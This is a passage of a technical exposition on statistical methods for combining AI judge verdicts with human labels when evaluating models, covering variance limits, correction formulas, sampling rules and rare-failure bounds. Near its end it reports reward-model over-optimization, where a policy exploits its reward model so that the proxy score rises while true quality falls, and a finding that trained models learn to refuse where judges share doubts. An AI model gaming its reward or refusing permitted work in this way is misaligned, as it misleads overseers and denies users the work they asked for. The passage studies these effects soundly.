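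In practice, the developer has to estimate λ from the same labels, which can make the result look more certain than it is. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, simulated comparisons of two equally good systems using 20 labels. A standard test that should have found a false difference in 5% of runs found one in 7% to 12%. A permutation test, which compares the result with what random sign changes in the data would produce, stayed close to 5%.

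### The factor-of-two limit

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no unbiased estimator has a lower variance than the weighted one, so switching to another unbiased estimator can't raise the ceiling. They assume that labels and verdicts are both yes-or-no, that people label a random sample, and that the developer has no model of how the scores depend on the prompt. The proof uses the Cramér-Rao bound, which sets a lower limit on an unbiased estimator's variance based on the Fisher information in the data.

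The paper's main theorem covers models that score at least as high as their judge's agreement rate. If that rate is at least 50%, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the factor is at most 2. People therefore still have to supply at least half the labels that would be needed without a judge, however many verdicts the developer buys.

A judge that passes every answer agrees with people on all the good answers and none of the bad ones, so its agreement rate equals the model's score, but its verdicts contain no information. Any judge that meets the theorem's condition makes at least as many mistakes as this one. Such a judge can still be useful, depending on which mistakes it makes. If 1% of answers are bad and the judge rejects all of them along with an equal number of good ones, its agreement rate is 99%, the same as the model's score, and ρ² is 0.495, just under the limit.

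When a task has two possible answers, the agreement rate is the judge's accuracy. The condition then holds when the judge is no better at the task than the model it is judging, which is usually the case when a developer evaluates a new state-of-the-art model. The theorem also covers crowdworkers who stand in for experts.

The limit is much lower if the new model correctly answers every question the judge does, and more. With two possible answers, the factor is then at most 1.125. The judge has the wrong answer on every question where the new model improves, so it counts each improvement as a mistake. Its raw verdicts therefore rank such models in reverse order. Dorner and colleagues illustrated this by having GPT-4 grade invented versions of Claude Sonnet, each with more wrong answers corrected than the last.

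The theorem is of little use for win rates. When two models are evenly matched, each scores 50%, so any judge that agrees with people more than half the time falls outside the theorem's condition. The savings then depend on how well the judge predicts human choices. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found that GPT-5.2 agreed with 68.34% of human preferences in a Chatbot Arena dataset. If its mistakes favored neither model and the win rate was 50%, ρ² would be (2 × 0.6834 − 1)², or about 0.13, and the judge would save about 13% of the labels.

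### Results on MMLU and MT-Bench

Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible factor for real models. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, they used each judge's own answers in place of the answer key. The factor stayed below two, and was often far below it, even when the judge was somewhat better than the model. The only exceptions came when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, it stayed below two even when the strongest model in the experiment judged the weakest.

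The MT-Bench experiment compared GPT-4's choices between pairs of chatbot answers with the majority choice of human experts. The factor came close to two for some of the six models but never reached it. GPT-4 agrees with experts on about 85% of these comparisons. A judge with that agreement rate and balanced mistakes has a factor of 1.96 when the win rate is 50% (first row of the table above). GPT-4's accuracy therefore explains this result more than the theorem does.

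A judge that is weaker overall may still be stronger in some subjects, so Dorner and colleagues also looked at MMLU's 57 subjects separately. The factor stayed below two in every subject when GPT-4 judged two stronger models, but exceeded two in six subjects when Claude judged GPT-4, a weaker model.

Newer models have long since overtaken all of these. But the theorem depends only on the judge's agreement rate relative to the model's score, so it still applies to better judges if the models they evaluate improve just as quickly.

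### Why high agreement can be worth little

Developers often justify an AI judge by its agreement rate, but a high rate doesn't guarantee any savings in human labels, even if the judge also gets the average right. Suppose 90% of answers are acceptable and the judge passes a random 90% without reading them. It agrees with people on 82% of answers and reports exactly the right share, yet its correlation with human labels is zero. Dorner and colleagues show that such judges can exist at any agreement rate of at least 50% but below 100%. The correct average doesn't help the developer, because confirming it takes as many human labels as measuring the model directly.

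If an AI judge agrees with human labels 85% of the time, its uncorrected scores can be 15 points too high for one model and 15 points too low for another. The ranking of two models is therefore guaranteed to be right only if their true scores differ by more than 30 points. But a judge with a low agreement rate can still rank models well. In a test on MMLU, a simulated judge that was right 60% of the time and otherwise picked a random wrong answer ranked the models almost perfectly, because its mistakes affected all of them alike.

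A more useful summary is Youden's J, which comes from medical testing:

J = (share of good answers the judge passes) + (share of bad answers it rejects) − 1.

J is zero for a judge that passes everything or decides at random, and 1 for a perfect judge. If b is the share of answers that are acceptable, then

4b(1 − b)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ |J|.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the savings were usually much closer to the lower limit. The running example's judge has a J of 0.7. With 90% acceptable answers, the limits are 0.18 and 0.70, and the actual ρ² is 0.26.

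J is harder to measure than the agreement rate, especially for a good model. If 90% of a model's answers are acceptable, a random sample of 100 labeled answers includes only about ten bad ones. With so few bad answers, the estimated share that the judge rejects has a standard error of about 11 percentage points.

### When people disagree with each other

Noise in the human labels also limits how many of them a judge can replace. Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already combined human judgments with automatic scores in essentially the same way. They collected 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions. Their automatic metrics, which mostly counted the words a text shared with a reference answer, saved only 7–13% of the labeling cost.

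They separate the quality of the metric from the noise in the labels. Let r be the correlation between the metric and the average opinion of many people. Let γ be the variance between people judging the same item, divided by the variance of average opinion across items. The sample efficiency factor is then

(1 + γ) / (1 + γ − r²).

This is the same ceiling as before, because noisy labels reduce ρ² to r²/(1 + γ). For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00, so even a metric that predicted average opinion perfectly could at most halve the number of labels needed. With noiseless labels, the existing metrics would have reduced that number by a factor of 1.42 to 1.69, instead of the 1.08 to 1.15 that the team achieved.

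Better questions can reduce the noise. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to edit a summary until it read well, and used the amount of editing as the score, γ fell to 0.36, which raises the ceiling for a perfect metric from 2 to 3.8. However, each label cost about $0.40 instead of $0.15, and the amount of editing measures something different from an overall rating.

### Correcting with the judge's error rates

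*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which measures the judge's accuracy separately on good and bad answers, puts those rates into a formula that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. The corrected share is

(judge's pass rate + share of bad answers rejected − 1) / J.

In the running example, this is (0.71 + 0.85 − 1)/0.70, which gives the correct 80%.

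This method's weakness is that dividing by J magnifies every error in the estimated rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the method is less precise than prediction-powered inference with λ = 1, unless the judge is perfect. With the best λ, prediction-powered inference has the lowest variance possible for yes-or-no labels, and fitting all the unknown rates by maximum likelihood does equally well.

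In the running example with unlimited judge verdicts, the Rogan-Gladen correction needs about 3,250 human labels to match an estimate from 2,000 human labels alone. It does worse than ignoring the judge because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates and discards the share of acceptable answers among them, which is direct evidence about the model.

Chen, Lu and colleagues also tried the methods on Chatbot Arena votes that compared Claude Opus 4 with three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and the methods could use a random 10% of them as human labels. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. The table shows the average width of the 90% confidence intervals for the win rate, where a width of 1 covers every possible value.

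| Method | Interval width |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.76–0.96 |
| Prediction-powered, λ = 1 | 0.35–0.44 |
| Prediction-powered, estimated λ | 0.27–0.30 |

The comparison leaves out the simplest method, averaging the human labels. By the standard formula, 41 to 49 labels give an interval 0.24 to 0.26 wide, so the judges apparently saved no human labels here. They were weak, with estimated J values from 0.14 to 0.46. With so few labels, estimating the correction can reduce precision by more than such a judge adds.

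### Comparing two models

Developers often want to know which of two models is better, and by how much. If both models answer the same prompts, the relevant ρ is the correlation between the judge's score differences and the human score differences. Gao and colleagues measured this correlation on six machine-translation datasets with 25 to 35 automatic metrics each. The average correlation with individual human scores was 0.27 to 0.43, depending on the dataset. For differences between two systems, it was 0.17 to 0.25.

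This is probably because part of a metric's correlation comes from telling easy sentences from hard ones, which doesn't help compare two translations of the same sentence. A correlation of 0.25 saves about 6% of the labels, though the best metrics do better than these averages.

Using the same prompts for both models is still usually the better design, because it removes the variation in difficulty from the human labels too. Gao and colleagues calculated that using separate inputs would raise the variance of the corrected estimate by 11% to 167% on average, depending on the dataset.

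Even a metric that seems precise must be corrected. The 95% confidence intervals computed from the raw scores of GEMBA, a judge based on a language model, were very narrow but contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. After correction, the intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were still narrower than those computed from human labels alone.

If a judge makes mistakes at the same rates for every model, the Rogan-Gladen correction can reuse error rates measured once, which avoids the expense of labeling answers from each new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this assumption on questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. On biology questions, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers from Gemma 3 12B. The table shows Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's,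 in percentage points, with 95% intervals.

| Method | Biology | Math |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan-Gladen, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Prediction-powered, separate labels | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In both subjects, the shared correction made the error larger and gave a confident result in favor of the wrong model. The math result is more worrying because the judge's J didn't differ clearly between the two models there, so a developer who checked would have found no obvious problem.

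Prediction-powered inference held up better because λ shrinks toward zero as J does, so with a useless judge the estimate relies on the human labels. The method still overstated the difference in biology, where its interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting J with a confidence interval for each model, and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models.

### Ways past the limit

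AI judges are most promising for tasks that are easier to judge than to do. If a judge makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model it evaluates, Dorner and colleagues show that it can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to 2/ε. A judge that makes a quarter as many mistakes could therefore replace up to seven of every eight human labels. Looking for a known security flaw in a program may be such a task, while deciding whether a new medical argument is sound probably isn't. A specialized judge can also exceed the limit if there is plenty of data to train it, but any new human labels it requires count toward the budget.

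Graded scores also help. A yes-or-no verdict treats an answer to which the judge assigns a 99% probability of being correct the same as one to which it assigns 55%, although people are more likely to accept the first. In the MMLU tests, Dorner and colleagues replaced the yes-or-no verdicts of Llama-3.1-405B with the probability it assigned to the evaluated model's answer. The factor rose for every model. It slightly exceeded two for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below two for Claude 3.5, which was more accurate than the judge. Dorner and colleagues also proved a version of the factor-of-two theorem for graded scores, but only for prediction-powered inference, not for every unbiased estimator.

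*Beyond Hard Labels* (Wang and Li, 2026) tested the probabilities that GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B assigned to categories when sorting news sentences, online comments and protest reports. The goal was to estimate differences between groups, such as how much more hate speech one platform has than another. With a weight of λ = 1, using the probabilities instead of only the most likely category reduced the error by 3.4% to 20.8%. Fitting a regression to the human labels made the single categories more useful, so adding probabilities then reduced the error by only 0.6% to 4.1%.

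That smaller gain was equivalent to saving 6–12% of the human labels on the news sentences and 7–11% on the protest reports. On the online comments, with 150 of them labeled, the saving ranged from zero to about 6%. Probabilities are therefore worth keeping when the judge provides them easily, but they replace only a small share of the human labels. The experiment also confirmed that setting λ to 1 can reduce accuracy. With that weight, single categories from every model gave less accurate results than human labels alone on the comments and protest reports.

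If the judge gives ratings from 1 to 5, the developer can estimate the average human score at each rating and use those averages in place of the ratings. In simulations by Chen, Lu and colleagues, this gave narrower intervals than a single weight when the relationship between ratings and human scores was not linear.

### How many human labels to order

Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns the variance formula into a rule for planning. The developer first works out how many labels the study would need without a judge, n*. If the judge assesses N answers in total, including the labeled ones, the number of human labels needed is

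n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N).

In Kim's example, n* is 200 and ρ² is 0.7. With 2,000 verdicts, 65 human labels are enough. Adding more verdicts can never reduce the number of human labels needed below n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60.

A ρ² of 0.7 is optimistic for evaluating a state-of-the-art model. It implies that a judge can reduce the human labels needed by up to a factor of 3.3, which the theorem rules out unless the judge's agreement rate is higher than the model's score. In the running example with 90% acceptable answers, ρ² is 0.26. Matching 2,000 human labels then takes about 1,705 labels with 4,000 verdicts, 1,525 with 20,000 and 1,490 with 200,000. Going from 20,000 to 200,000 verdicts saves only 35 labels, which would cost far less than the 180,000 extra verdicts.

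The developer has to estimate ρ² before using the formula, and a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If the true correlation is 0.5, a pilot with 50 labels will typically put it between 0.3 and 0.7. The estimate of ρ² could then be between about 0.1 and 0.5, and the developer could plan for between 1,000 and 1,800 labels instead of 2,000. If the estimate is too high, the developer will order too few labels and get a wider interval than planned.

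A pilot on one kind of answer may also be a poor guide to another. Kim cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of the same task, where 1 is perfect agreement. If the pilot is a random sample of the answers the developer wants to measure, its labels can count toward the final total, so the pilot need not require extra labels.

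## Which of the judge's verdicts should people check, and how many?

The corrected estimates above use a random sample of human labels, in which every answer has the same chance of a check. Many of those checks go to verdicts the judge almost never gets wrong. Survey statisticians faced a similar problem long before AI judges, and in 1934 Jerzy Neyman worked out how to divide a sample among groups so that the overall average is as precise as possible. Group h should get

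n_h = n × N_h S_h / Σ N_k S_k

of the n checks, where N_h is the number of answers in the group and S_h is the standard deviation of whatever people are measuring. For a corrected estimate, that is the gap between the human label and the judge's verdict.

Suppose the running example's judge, which is right 85% of the time, is right on 99% of routine answers and 64% of difficult ones. Routine answers make up 60% of the total. If the judge's mistakes go in both directions equally often, the standard deviation of the gap is the square root of the error rate, which is 0.1 for routine answers and 0.6 for difficult ones. Multiplying each by its group's share of the answers gives 0.06 and 0.24, so a fifth of the checks should go to routine answers and four fifths to difficult ones. This split needs 40% fewer checks than a random sample to reach the same precision.

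The square root is important because, for any set of groups, checking each group in proportion to its number of mistakes gives an estimate no more precise than a random sample would. For example, difficult answers contain 96% of the judge's mistakes, but if a developer sent them 96% of the checks, the few checks on routine answers would leave that group's average too uncertain.

### The best fixed rate

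Neyman's rule divides a given number of checks but doesn't say how many to buy. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, solve for that number too. In the simplest version, the judge assesses every answer and people check each one with the same probability p. Let V be the variance of the human labels, M the average squared gap between label and verdict, and r the cost ratio. Each answer then costs p + r human labels and contributes a variance of V − M + M/p. The variance of the final estimate, for a fixed budget, is proportional to the product

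(p + r)(V − M + M/p),

which is smallest at

p = √(r × M / (V − M)).

This holds if M is less than V/(1 + r). If M is larger, the verdicts use more of the budget than they are worth, and people should label everything.

In the running example, r is 0.01. M is 0.15, because the squared gap is 1 whenever the judge is wrong. If 70% of answers are acceptable, V is 0.21, so people should check √(0.01 × 0.15/0.06), or about 16% of the answers. This costs 19% less than an equally precise estimate from human labels alone. If 90% are acceptable, V is 0.09, which is less than M, so the raw verdicts are useless.

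Calibration makes these verdicts useful. When 90% of answers are acceptable, people accept 98% of the answers the judge passes, but they also accept 61% of those it rejects, so 0 is a poor prediction for a rejected answer. Predicting 0.98 for a pass and 0.61 for a rejection, instead of 1 and 0, reduces M from 0.15 to 0.067. The table shows the result for the same judge at different shares of acceptable answers.

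| Acceptable answers | Share to check, raw verdicts | Saving | Share to check, calibrated | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12% | 30% | 10% | 39% |
| 70% | 16% | 19% | 11% | 34% |
| 80% | 39% | 1% | 13% | 28% |
| 90% | 100% | 0% | 17% | 17% |
| 95% | 100% | 0% | 23% | 8% |

The calibrated savings are smaller than the share of labels the same judge can replace when its verdicts are free. That share is 45% when 70% of answers are acceptable and 26% when 90% are. The calibrated savings also don't account for any labels bought only for calibration.

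Human checks take most of the budget even when people check only one answer in nine. If 70% of answers are acceptable and the judge is calibrated, $20,000 pays for verdicts on about 16,500 answers and human checks on about 1,835 of them, with the checks taking 92% of the budget. The resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 3,040 human labels alone.

A developer doesn't need to find the exact best rate. In this case, checking 5% or 25% of the answers instead of 11% still saves 31% of the budget. But checking only 1% requires a 12% larger budget than using human labels alone.

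### Checking more where the judge is likely to be wrong

Angelopoulos and colleagues then let the probability of a check vary from answer to answer. Let u(x) be the expected squared gap on answer x. The best rule is

π(x) = min(γ√u(x), 1),

which is Neyman's square root again, except that no answer can have more than a 100% chance of a check. The scale γ is

γ = √((r + q) / (V − m)),

where q is the share of answers that people always check and m is the part of M that comes from the remaining answers. A simple search over possible cutoffs finds the best q.

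For the routine and difficult answers described above, if 70% of answers are acceptable, q is zero and γ is 0.41. People check 4% of routine answers and 24% of difficult ones. This saves 50% compared with human labels alone, while the best fixed rate saves 19%.

The cap applies when 90% of answers are acceptable. People then check 22% of the routine answers and label every difficult one, so the judge's verdicts on the difficult answers no longer affect the estimate. This saves 33%, even though the raw verdicts would save nothing at any fixed checking rate. The judge is too unreliable on average to help, but it is very reliable on 60% of the answers, and a developer who can identify those answers can make use of its verdicts on them.

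In practice that knowledge is limited, and the gains in the paper's experiments varied a lot. The best-known result is an estimate of how often GPT-4 beats Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena. The variable rule reached a typical error of five percentage points with about 40% of the usual budget. However, the "strong rater" in this test was also an AI: the majority verdict from ten runs of Gemini 1.5 Flash. The cheap judge was a small Gemma model trained to predict Gemini's choices on other pairs of chatbots, so it probably predicted Gemini's choices better than it would have predicted those of human voters.

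The target precision was also modest. For a yes-or-no rating, 100 random labels always give a typical error of five percentage points or less, so the rule saved about 60 ratings. It saved more when the target was more precise.

The experimenters took the rule's settings from comparisons of other chatbots. When they had no such data, they collected the strong rater's ratings on the first 200 items and used them to calibrate the judge and estimate V, M and γ. These ratings also counted toward the final estimate, but the improvement over using the strong rater alone was smaller than with settings taken from other chatbots.

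One test with this warm-up did use human labels, which recorded whether a system's answers were correct and supported by the document it cited. The variable rule beat the fixed rate only slightly in that test because the judge's estimated uncertainty was similar for every answer. The fixed rate still improved substantially on using the strong rater alone in all the experiments, so it is a sensible starting point for a developer who can't yet predict where the judge fails.

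On several datasets, both rules fell far short of an oracle policy that used the judge's true error on every item. Angelopoulos and colleagues take the gap as a reason to work on better uncertainty estimates. Part of the gap will probably remain, because the oracle uses the outcome of each label. If people split 50–50 on an answer, even a perfect uncertainty estimate can't predict how the next person will judge it.

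### Overconfident judges

The variable rule builds on *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024), which fixes the number of labels in advance and gives each item a chance of being checked in proportion to a model's uncertainty about it. It then divides each correction by that chance. This keeps the estimate correct on average however poor the uncertainty scores are, but poor scores can make it extremely noisy. If a person happens to check an answer that had a 0.1% chance of being checked, and the judge was wrong about it, the correction counts 1,000 times. In a set of 10,000 answers, that moves the estimate by ten percentage points.

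Zrnic and Candès therefore mix the targeted rule with a uniform one:

π_mixed(x) = (1 − τ) × π(x) + τ × (n/N),

where n is the number of checks and N the number of items. Any τ above zero guarantees every item some chance of a check. They choose τ from past data if they have it, and otherwise use 0.5 as the default when labels arrive one at a time.

This floor of random checks sacrifices little precision. Suppose the developer believes that the judge is wrong on 0.01% of routine answers, when the true figure is 1%. Neyman's rule then assigns so few checks to routine answers that the variance is 38% higher than with random checks alone. If the developer instead spends half the budget on random checks, the variance is 36% lower than with random checks alone, close to the 40% reduction from knowing the true error rates.

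A floor can help even when the uncertainty scores are accurate. For yes-or-no labels, Zrnic and Candès measure uncertainty as twice the smaller of the two predicted probabilities. If the judge is well calibrated and reports the likelier answer, this is twice its error rate. Checking in proportion to the error rate gains nothing over random checking, as shown above. In the example with routine and difficult answers, giving half the budget to uniform checks reduces variance by 36% compared with random checking.

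Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found that checking where a model is uncertain can give less precise estimates than checking at random. This happened when they estimated approval of Joe Biden's political messaging from survey data collected after the 2020 election, using a predictive model trained on a small dataset. They also ran three tests with labels for political bias in news articles, politeness in online requests and misinformation in headlines. In these tests, choosing items by GPT-4o's stated confidence often gave wide intervals, because the model was overconfident and many items had a tiny chance of being checked.

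Their remedy is to set the probability of a check in proportion to

(targeted probability)^(1−ρ) × (uniform probability)^ρ,

where ρ = 0 is fully targeted and ρ = 1 is uniform. An initial batch of labels, which counts toward the budget, shows how large the judge's errors are on different kinds of items. The algorithm picks the ρ that gives the lowest variance if those error estimates are themselves off by a certain amount. With little initial data, it stays close to uniform checking, and it moves toward targeting as the error estimates improve. In the experiments it was essentially never worse than either uniform or targeted checking, and sometimes much better than both. Li and colleagues caution that the result is sensitive to how much error the algorithm allows for.

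At ρ = 0.5, this formula takes the square root of the targeted probability, so a rule that samples in proportion to error rates becomes Neyman's rule. But the formula doesn't guarantee every verdict a minimum chance of being checked. If a judge claims 100% confidence in a verdict, the targeted probability is zero and stays zero for any ρ below 1. A developer whose judge does this should mix in some uniform sampling, as Zrnic and Candès do, or cap the stated confidence below 100%.

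### Ranking several models

A leaderboard needs a score for every model, and people can compare any two of them on any prompt. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, look for the labeling policy that minimizes the sum of the variances of the scores, which is the A-criterion from optimal design. For a pair of models and a given prompt, the best probability of buying a label is

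√(w / (λc)), kept between α and 1.

Here c is the price of the label, and λ is set so that expected spending matches the budget. The quantity w is large when people are likely to disagree about the pair and the outcome strongly affects the scores. The developer chooses the floor α.

The policy deliberately sends people close calls because the goal is to measure the average vote, and a vote that could go either way adds the most uncertainty to that average. In training, by contrast, labels on close calls are often wasted. To predict how evenly people will split, the developer needs past votes or a judge. If the judge predicts a clear winner but people are divided, the policy collects too few labels on that pair, though the floor limits the damage.

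The gains were small in a test on artificial data with a budget of 2,000. The table shows the mean squared error of the scores over 50 runs, multiplied by 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of score | A-optimal policy | Random labeling |
|---|---|---|
| Average win probability | 0.130 ± 0.031 | 0.141 ± 0.030 |
| Bradley-Terry | 2.861 ± 0.670 | 2.974 ± 0.585 |
| Rank centrality | 0.017 ± 0.004 | 0.020 ± 0.005 |

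The error is 4% to 15% lower with the A-optimal policy, but the intervals overlap in every row. Frauen and colleagues report this as support for their theory, but it is weak evidence that a developer would notice the difference.

Leaderboards usually adapt as votes come in, for example by showing people the top models more often. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* proves that if the probability of showing people a certain pair of models falls toward zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can improve at the usual rate, in which the error halves each time the total number of votes quadruples. A fixed AI judge can't restore that rate, because its verdicts contain no information about how people's votes differ from them.

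To see why, suppose a pair always receives at least 10% of the votes. After 10,000 votes, people have compared that pair at least 1,000 times, and the standard error of its win rate is at most 1.6 percentage points. After a million votes, it is at most 0.16 points. Now suppose instead that the pair's chance of selection on vote number t is 1/√t. It receives about 200 of the first 10,000 votes and 2,000 of the first million, so the standard error falls only from 3.5 points to 1.1. A hundred times as many votes reduce the error by a factor of about three instead of ten. The only exception in the paper is a judge that reproduces every human vote, which is impossible if people's choices are partly random.

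A good judge does allow the minimum number of random comparisons to be lower. The paper's method, PP-Rank, estimates how far the developer can reduce them without making the ranking less precise than one from human votes alone. In a simulation with four models priced from $0.07 to $40 per million tokens, this let the developer run the expensive models less often, which cut costs by 53% with a judge given the true probability of every vote, 14% with a mediocre judge and 0.2% with an uninformative one.

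Adaptive sampling also requires weighting each vote by the inverse of its selection probability. In another test, a reward model simulated the human votes, and most comparisons went to the leading models. With these weights, nominal 90% confidence intervals for the score differences contained the true value 88% of the time in the worst case. Without them, worst-case coverage was 40% for an estimate from human votes alone and 0% for a standard prediction-powered estimate.

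The benefits were considerable when the method did use the weights. With 10,000 simulated votes, uniform sampling certified the best of ten models in 38% of trials. Concentrating the votes on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%, and adding an AI judge raised it to 74%.

### Checking the judge itself

Sometimes the developer mainly wants to know whether a judge is reliable enough to use. *Metric Match* uses other AI models to choose a sample for this purpose. If people can rate 20 texts, the method draws 20 random sets of 20 texts each. For each set, it computes how closely the judge's scores track those of the other models. People then rate the set whose figure is closest to the figure for the whole collection. The idea is that a set that is typical of how the judge agrees with other models is probably also typical of how it agrees with people.

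The experiments covered five judges, four datasets and budgets of 5 to 50 texts. Compared with random selection, the method reduced the average error in the estimated reliability by 18.7%, equivalent to using 32.5% fewer labels. In a medical example, it needed 25 ratings instead of 50. At five minutes per rating and $500 an hour, that saved $1,041.67.

A developer uses the method only once, though, and in a single trial it came closer to the truth than random selection only 53.8% of the time. Its lower average error probably comes more from avoiding the worst samples than from improving typical ones. The advantage also faded as the budget grew. On one common measure of reliability, the method beat random selection in 64% of single trials with a budget of five texts and 48% with 50. *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, an earlier paper by Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, tested seven sampling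 methods for the same task and reported improvements in precision of up to 41% over random sampling.

Metric Match has a smaller typical error, but its estimate isn't guaranteed to be unbiased. That is reasonable with ten labels, when an unbiased estimate may be too noisy to use. But the method depends on the other models disagreeing with the judge in similar ways to people. If all the models overlook the same kind of mistake, a set can match perfectly and still contain too few examples of that mistake.

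### Rare, serious failures

All the rules so far aim for a precise average, so they can be a poor guide to rare but serious failures, such as revealing a customer's private data. If people check n answers and find no such failure, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the failure could never happen.

It makes more sense to ask how common the failure could be without showing up. If it occurs in a share p of answers, the chance that n random checks are all clean is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

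p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

which is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 300 clean checks, the developer can rule out rates above 1%, at a cost of $3,000. The whole $20,000 budget, spent on 2,000 clean checks, rules out rates above 0.15%. An assistant that gives a million answers a day could still fail 1,500 times a day. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take 30,000 clean checks and cost $300,000.

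A clean result is also weak evidence that the failure doesn't exist. If it occurs once in 1,000 answers, 300 random checks will miss it 74% of the time. If the expert finds one failure in the 300 checks, the upper bound rises from 1% to about 1.6%. The formula also assumes that the expert always recognizes the failure. An expert who notices only 80% of such failures needs a quarter more checks for the same bound.

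An AI judge can find many more of these failures, but it helps much less in putting an upper limit on their number. Suppose the developer has $20,000 and spends $10,000 of it on the judge's verdicts for 100,000 answers. The judge flags 500 as dangerous, and experts check all 500 for $5,000 and confirm 50 failures. If the whole budget had gone to expert checks of 2,000 random answers, they would probably have found only one or two. The remaining $5,000 pays for checks of 500 random unflagged answers. If experts find no failures among them, the developer can only say that the failure rate among unflagged answers is below 0.6%, so the judge could have missed almost 600 failures.

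The bound would be much tighter if the developer knew what share of failures the judge catches. If the judge flags all of 14 known failures, the developer can rule out a catch rate below 80%, because such a judge would flag all 14 less than 5% of the time. The 14 failures must come from a source other than the judge's own flags, such as user complaints. They must also resemble the failures that occur in use, and those the developer writes as tests may be easier to spot.

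Targeted checks weaken the bound, because the failures could all be among the answers that people check least. If each of N answers has at least a probability f of a check, and all the checks are clean, the upper bound is about

3 / (f × N).

In the example with 70% acceptable answers, $20,000 buys about 15,100 verdicts and 1,850 checks under the variable rule. The same number of clean random checks would rule out failure rates above 0.16%, but the targeted checks rule out only rates above 0.49% because routine answers have just a 4% chance of being checked. If some answers have no chance of being checked, clean checks on other answers can't put an upper bound on their failure rate.

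The developer can use the formula to choose the minimum chance of checking each answer. With about 16,500 judged answers, a 2% minimum requires about 330 checks, which cost about $3,300. If no failures turn up, the developer can rule out failure rates above 0.9%. The rest of the money can go to checks where the judge seems most likely to be wrong.

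## What happens to the split when the model changes or outgrows its raters?

A spot check applies to the model that wrote the answer, and it is only as reliable as the person who made it. Training changes the model, and the best models now answer some questions more reliably than the experts who grade them. The estimates so far have treated both the model and the reliability of its raters as fixed.

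### How training undermines a judge

Suppose a policy writes 100 answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest judge score. That answer is probably good, but the judge probably overrates it too, because high quality and overrating both raise the score. If quality and the judge's errors are independent and vary equally, an answer that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average. Quality still rises with the score in this case, but more slowly.

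A worse problem arises when the policy moves toward answers unlike those people labeled. For example, longer answers may have been better among those labeled, so the reward model learned to reward length. The policy then writes longer and longer answers, past the point where length helps, and quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. Researchers call this over-optimization.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect with a large reward model standing in for people and smaller ones trained on its choices. As the policy moved away from its starting point, its score from the small reward model kept rising, while its score from the large one rose, peaked and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The large model's score followed

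d(α − βd)

when the small model picked the best of n answers, and

d(α − β log d)

under reinforcement learning. Here α describes the initial improvement and β how quickly over-optimization erodes it. For best-of-n, the true score peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone.

More labels raised the true score and reduced the over-optimization. Four times as many labels helped substantially, while four passes over the same labels did no better than one. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, though, reward models of every size barely beat chance. The whole $20,000 budget in the running example buys about that many, but the threshold comes from GPT-3 models, and a developer today would start from a much better model.

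Using every label directly doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits the win rates of policies trained on comparisons without a reward model well. Adding judges helps only with mistakes they don't share. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when all the judges in a panel are doubtful about the same kind of answer, the trained model learns to refuse.

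### How far a given number of labels can take a policy

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) looked for the best true reward achievable with each number of labels. They used a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters and trained models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of its comparisons. Each small model then picked the best of up to 8,192 responses to each new prompt.

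The peak true reward grew roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest model, this formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment rules out fast growth but barely distinguishes log M from its square root. The same pattern appeared when noise reversed about a third of the labels.

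The team's theory puts an upper limit on the gain over the starting model:

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

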